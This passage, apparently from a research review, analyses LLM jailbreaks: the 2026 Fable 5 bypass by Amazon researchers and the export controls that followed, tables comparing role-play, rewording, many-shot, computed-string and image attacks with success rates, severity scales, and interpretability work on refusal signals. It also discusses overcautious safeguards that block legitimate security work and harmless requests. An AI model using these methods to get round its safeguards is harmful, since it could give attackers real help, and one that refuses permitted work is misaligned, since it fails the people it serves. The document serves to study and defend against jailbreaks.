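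The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

This was an unusual use of export controls. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

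On 26 June, the government allowed a set of approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, described the Amazon report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had given her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

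The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use these demonstrations to understand a flaw and check that a fix works, but an attacker may be able to turn one into a real attack.

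Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic ran it itself. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a test with known and planted flaws may not show whether the same approach could make Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models.

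### The dispute

The government's order gave no specific reason. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. An official also said the government did not consider other companies' models a threat because none surpassed Mythos.

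The two sides were therefore partly talking about different risks. The government was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic answered that this failure had exposed nothing dangerous. Both could be right, because a harmless bypass can be an early sign of a more serious weakness or affect only requests that were never dangerous.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the restrictions would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether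 national security was the real motive for the restrictions, citing the administration's hostility to the company.

Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

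More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine. Most had not read the Amazon report. Moussouris, who had read it, argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is ordinary defensive work. A model that could not do this would be less useful to defenders, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models that US export controls do not cover.

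She also denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. But Fable 5 refused the task in one form and helped with it in another, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic also later called the technique a bypass. Her stronger point is that the safeguard was blocking legitimate work. Whether the researchers bypassed it is a separate question from whether doing so was dangerous.

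### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

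The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different one. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris was right that stopping the technique would make the model less useful for some legitimate work, but wrong if she meant that no classifier could stop it. In a July post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders and waste computing power.

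When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's comparison, that model could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so a blocked user may still get help with tasks as easy as those in the Amazon report. The block matters more for harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is difficult to protect by blocking subjects, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic divided requests into four categories:

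| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
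| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful, and 100 of 10,000 requests are. If it blocks every request with an estimated chance above 50%, it might stop 90 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 10%, it might stop 99 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The lower threshold lets through one harmful request instead of ten, but it blocks 450 more harmless requests.

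Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The company can narrow the margin. Anthropic says it later changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless biology questions set it off.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A safety margin also means that some jailbreaks reach only material that is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three levels:

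- A **minor jailbreak** gets an answer from within the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but none of the clearly harmful help that the safeguards mainly exist to block.
- A **narrow harmful jailbreak** gets the model to do a specific harmful task. Anthropic usually considers the severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it.
- A **universal jailbreak** unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

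Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor. Most of the Amazon finding fits that label, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic's table lists exploit development as high-risk, but this exploit was simple enough for every model Anthropic tested to reproduce.

Pliny the Liberator, who is known for publishing jailbreaks, also claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained its system prompt. Anthropic disputed that his examples showed a real failure of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A leaked system prompt would not prove such a failure, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

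In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either a harmless answer or a minor finding that gave attackers no special advantage. This is the company's judgement of its own product, and it covers only reported cases. A few of Franco's automated attacks succeeded, which is further evidence that Fable 5 is not immune but does not show that a universal jailbreak exists.

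### A scale from 0 to 4

While the export controls were in force, the White House and Anthropic discussed common benchmarks for judging future jailbreaks. The talks covered how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, what abilities it exposes and what practical consequences it has, according to *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

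The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four criteria, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It substantially speeds up even experts |
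| Breadth | How many different targets or attacks does it work on? | The same technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It works quickly and needs little skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It is public or easy to guess |

Scorers add up the four scores to get an initial level. They cannot lower this level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix is possible. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

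If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would probably score CJS-0. The technique was fairly easy to discover, but that does not make a jailbreak severe if it provides nothing useful.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. In two of its three hypothetical examples, set in that month, a jailbroken model finds the vulnerability before any other tool can, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, when every security scanner can detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, but attackers now have better tools.

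This makes the scale useful for deciding what to fix first, since an urgent repair does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. One company's score also depends on what others release. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on this scale even though Fable 5's safeguards have not improved. The score measures the danger added by one jailbreak rather than the total danger from all the models that can do the same thing.

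Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and normally stays the same, but a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale can become outdated whenever a stronger public tool appears. Scorers would therefore need to record the date and the tools they used for comparison.

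In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The main difference may be the absence of discoverability, although the Forum could be treating it as part of ease of deployment.

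### Reporting jailbreaks to developers

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that connects researchers with companies. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

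*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which Adam Gleave of FAR.AI co-wrote, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give people a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, has had an uneven experience with them, according to Gleave and his co-authors. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could help resolve disputes over severity, but researchers would still have no assurance that a developer would fix what they reported.

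## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the jailbreaks described so far need only black-box access, and amateurs can carry out several of them. The cases differ more in what the attacker varies and in how well each method still works against newer safeguards.

| Case | Access | What the attacker varies | Skill and cost | Transfer | Remedy tried | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
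| Role-play and persuasion | Prompts only | The speaker or the reasons to comply | Low; minutes to hours | Often good | Blocking known prompts, output filters | Stock prompts mostly fail; persuasion still helps |
| Rewording | Prompts only | Language, tense or style | Low; a model can do it | Broad but uneven | Safety training on the missing form | Old encodings mostly fail; literary styles often work |
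| Long conversations | Prompts only; invented histories need a developer's interface | The text before the request | Low to moderate | Broad | Checking the whole conversation | Still work; rates vary widely |
| Computed strings | White-box to make, prompts to use | Added nonsense text | Programming skill, hours of computing | Now rare outside a model's family | Perplexity filters, random changes | Weak on leading closed models |
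| Models attacking models | Prompts only | The whole prompt, after each reply | Skill to set up, then cheap | Instructions carry over | Training on the attacks found | Still work, at low rates on the best models |
| Repeated words | Prompts only | A harmless task | Low; $200 for thousands of passages | Poor | Filters for repetition | Filters stop the original; other extraction methods worked in 2025 |
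| Images | White-box for computed pixels, prompts for pictures of text | Pixels, or where the request appears | High for pixels, low for text | Poor for pixels, good for text | Cleaning, detectors | Few tests |
| Random variation and speech | Prompts only | Spelling, layout or sound | Low skill, many tries | The method transfers; single prompts seldom work twice | Monitoring, checking each prompt | Few tests |
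| Classifier-guarded systems | Prompts only | Whatever gets past both model and classifier | Many expert hours, or an automated attacker | Little published evidence | Better classifiers, bounties, bans | Still possible, at a higher cost |
| Claude Fable 5 | Prompts only | How the user framed a security task | Several manual steps | No published test | A new classifier | The classifier stops over 99% of attempts |

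Jailbreaks that disguise a request in a fixed way have lost the most effectiveness. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, encodings, ciphers, DAN-style role-play and similar templates succeeded in under 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An attacker model that tried many revisions of a prompt succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. A single persuasive message succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.4% with Fable 5, but on 7.6% with the newer Fable 5.1.

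All three models are from Anthropic, whose models have resisted disguises better than most in other studies, so old templates may still work on other developers' models. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on revised prompts came mostly from how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of those prompts and Fable 5 answered 56%. Among the prompts they answered, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, about 10%.

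### Testing the two explanations

A jailbreak based on competing objectives should weaken when the pressure on the model to comply is removed. One based on mismatched generalisation should fail if the model cannot read the input or its safety training covered that input.

Role-play and persuasion fit the explanation of competing objectives well, since compliance rose in the Wharton experiments when only the reasons to comply changed. Rewording fits mismatched generalisation well, since the most effective cipher failed on GPT-3.5, which could not read it, and training on past-tense requests nearly stopped past-tense jailbreaks.

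Other cases need both explanations. The cipher prompts also relied on a role and harmful sample answers. Wei and colleagues found that their computer encoding worked best when the reply was encoded too. They suggest that what a model has already written helps determine whether it refuses, which is also why an agreeable opening works. Attacks that used pictures of text needed both the picture and a message asking the model to cooperate.

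In long conversations, the model also learns from examples in the prompt, which neither explanation describes. The two explanations only partly fit computed strings. The search looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply agreeably, which suggests competing objectives, and safety training is unlikely to cover the nonsensical strings it produces. But neither fact explains why one string works when a random string of the same length does not. There is no separate explanation for attacker models, since they write whatever kind of prompt succeeds.

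Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort 43 text jailbreaks by four weaknesses instead of two:

- gaps in what training covered
- patterns of human behaviour that the model has learned
- attention that long or distracting prompts draw away from the harmful request
- the tendency to continue a reply in the way it began

Under the finer categories, 31 of the 43 methods fall under more than one weakness, and many-shot jailbreaking falls under three. The categories therefore don't give each jailbreak a single cause, but they help a defender choose a remedy, such as broader training for the first weakness and checks while the model is writing for the last.

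The repeated-word attack doesn't fit well under either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. ChatGPT leaked data when it failed at a harmless task, so helpfulness did not override refusal. Its training as an assistant probably included no such long repetitions, which loosely resembles mismatched generalisation. But mismatched generalisation requires the model to understand the input, and the experiments on Llama 2 suggest a malfunction in how the model processes repetition.

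Computed images also fit the two explanations poorly. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both to models that accept images. This works for pictures of text, which the model can read, but the pattern in a computed image has no such meaning. Safety training that used only text left out ordinary photographs too, yet computed images drew far more harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 than photographs did. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which bring out an ability the model has, from older attacks, which make a model err. Computed images use the methods of those older attacks to achieve a jailbreak.

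Attacks that use random variation succeed mostly by chance. Classifiers are a second system with their own gaps, so the main model's training explains only part of the problem. The Fable 5 bypass looks like mismatched generalisation because it depended on the form of the request, but the developer also faced a conflict between helping defenders and stopping attackers.

### Safety training that stops after the first words

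The two explanations describe training in general terms. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific weakness in safety training, which mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

Researchers compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained-only versions. Given a harmful request and part of a harmful answer, the two versions of each model differed greatly in their predictions for the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal. A model can therefore look safe just by learning to begin with a refusal.

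Ordinary training encourages this shortcut. A model that nearly always begins by refusing rarely writes the start of a harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise it for continuing one. People who write example replies also have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse.

If h₁ is the opening of a harmful answer and h₂ the rest, then for a request x

P(harmful answer) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁)

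Training can make the product small by reducing only the first factor, as shallow training does in this invented example. Deeper training in the same example reduces both factors.

| Safety training | Chance of a harmful opening | Chance of continuing it | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Shallow | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Deeper | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |

Shallow and deeper training both look excellent in an ordinary test. But if an attacker gets the model to write the opening of a harmful answer, the model with shallow training continues 80% of the time and the one with deeper training 5%. In 1,000 independent tries, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 55% with shallow training and 5% with deeper training.

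To deepen the safety training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the reply began with part of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates before and after the fine-tuning, as judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
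| Reply already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed strings, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computed strings, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for random token choice, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied settings for random token choice, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Computed strings kept more of their effect than the other attacks, so they probably don't work only through an agreeable opening. The deeper training did not reliably protect the model from further training on harmful examples.

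Later work supports the idea that safety training can affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models and found that it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer continues. These signs appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's reply, and much less in the words of the answer itself. A model may therefore contain information that could stop a harmful answer but not use it.

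### One refusal signal or several

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the refusal direction is the difference between the average lists for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (3, 0), and a jailbreak that lowered the first number from 4 to 1 would make a harmful request look harmless on this measure. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the refusal direction causes models to refuse.

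The researchers found such a direction in each of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the signal along it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. These effects show that the signal was a cause of refusal.

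In Qwen 1.8B, a small model, a computed string reduced the refusal signal to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model and warned that their findings might not hold for the leading closed models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal, and proposed training models to refuse even when it is missing.

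Other researchers soon found that a single direction was too simple an explanation of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions in which no direction has a negative weight. Some of the directions also work independently, meaning that interfering with one leaves the others' effects intact.

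Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes and replies to questions too vague to answer. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Arditi's result therefore still describes what happens when researchers manipulate the signal, but it oversimplifies how models represent refusal.

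### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested this by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal usually changed the answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal signal generally did not. Strengthening the refusal signal could still make the model refuse the request when given it directly. The harm signal was clearest at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal just before the reply.

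This distinction may resolve an apparent conflict about computed strings. Arditi's team found that these strings strongly suppressed the refusal signal, but noted that an earlier study had found models' representation of harm largely unchanged by them. Both findings can be true if the two signals are separate.

The distinction also offers a way to look for evidence of the two general explanations inside a model. If competing objectives cause a failure, the model should still detect harm but not refuse, whereas if mismatched generalisation causes it, the model might not detect the harm at all. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the signals for harm and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak.

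| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN-style persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by an attacker model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona and hidden-code cases match the predictions. PAIR is harder to explain because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active, so that signal alone cannot determine the outcome. Mismatched generalisation also does not always hide the harm, since in the studies of rare languages some models had a clear internal sign of harm and still failed to refuse.

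Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied role-play jailbreaks in three model families in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how much the two differed inside the model, with and without a role-play prompt. In successful jailbreaks, the difference remained strong at the request but weakened just before the answer. Undoing selected internal changes made the models refuse again, which is evidence that those changes helped cause the jailbreak. A persona, scenario or set of instructions that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others.

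Suppression alone doesn't easily explain some results. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks reduced the harm signal strongly in Vicuna 13B but much less in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, one persona jailbreak succeeded about 97% of the time although the signal fell relatively little. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) argues that successful attacks bypass safety features that remain active. In its data, attack success correlated with changes in the paths between a model's internal features (r = 0.46), but not significantly with suppression of safety features (r = −0.13). The reported significance levels imply only about 30 pairs of prompts, too few to rule out a moderate effect of suppression.

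Defences may also be able to use the separate harm and refusal signals. A detector based on Qwen2's own harm signal classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harm and refusal signals together, both before and during a reply. This cut the average attack success rate on two open models to less than a quarter of its original level, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The tests covered four attacks, so they don't show how well the training would work against an attacker who knew about it.

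### The argument that some jailbreak always exists

Training can make harmful answers rare, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions rarity is not enough. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. A prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text. Suppose the initial odds of the bad part are one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. After three such sentences the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to one in favour of the bad part.

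The theorem guarantees that a prompt of about this many sentences can bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β measures how much evidence each sentence provides. From experiments on Llama models, the researchers estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences for the lower value of ln(1/α) and 6.7 for the higher one. Making the bad part about 160,000 times rarer thus adds only two or three sentences.

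Wolf and colleagues also analysed three ways to resist such prompts. With a protective system prompt, the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer generates n replies and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt has to be only ln(n)/β sentences longer, which is about one sentence when n is 100 and β is 5.

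The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The bad part has some weight, however small.
- Its text remains distinguishable from the good part's as the prompt grows.
- It behaves badly on average after every possible prompt.
- The model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker can enter a long enough prompt.

The first assumption is easy to accept for a model that has learned from harmful text. The second and third are stronger, because real models may not divide neatly into two such parts. The researchers could not extract a bad part from a real model, so they substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to behave disagreeably. The original model began to misbehave after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. This supports the mechanism for attitudes, but it is little evidence of whether a prompt can produce accurate instructions for a weapon.

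The paper also reports that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in a pretrained one. It conjectures that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If so, safety training would undo some of its own protection, but the paper leaves the question open.

### Security as a matter of cost

The theorem shows that a jailbreak exists, but a defender also needs to know how hard it is to find and use one. Wolf and colleagues note that better training lengthens the required prompt, so a limit on prompt length could provide some protection. The theorem also covers only the model. A separate classifier can block the prompt or the answer, and a company can ban the account.

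Suppose each jailbreak attempt costs 10 cents and works once in 1,000 times, so an attacker spends $100 on average to succeed. If the company also bans the account after every 50 attempts on average, and a new account costs $20, the attacker needs about 20 new accounts, which adds $400. The bans make a successful jailbreak five times as expensive, even though each attempt is as likely to work as before. Real safeguards can make a larger difference, as UK AISI's comparison of ten minutes with more than seven hours of expert work shows.

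Imperfect safeguards are still useful, but only while an attack takes more time or money than it is worth to the attacker. A criminal who wants one phishing email may give up after an hour, while a government can pay for weeks of work. Attacks also become easier when someone publishes a jailbreak or automates the search. Most of the successful attacks in Franco's study needed only one or two revisions by an attacker model running on local hardware.

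Defenders also cannot count on a disguised request producing a worse answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks and reached the conclusion in its title, although the two disguises tested on Claude Opus 4 made that model much less accurate.
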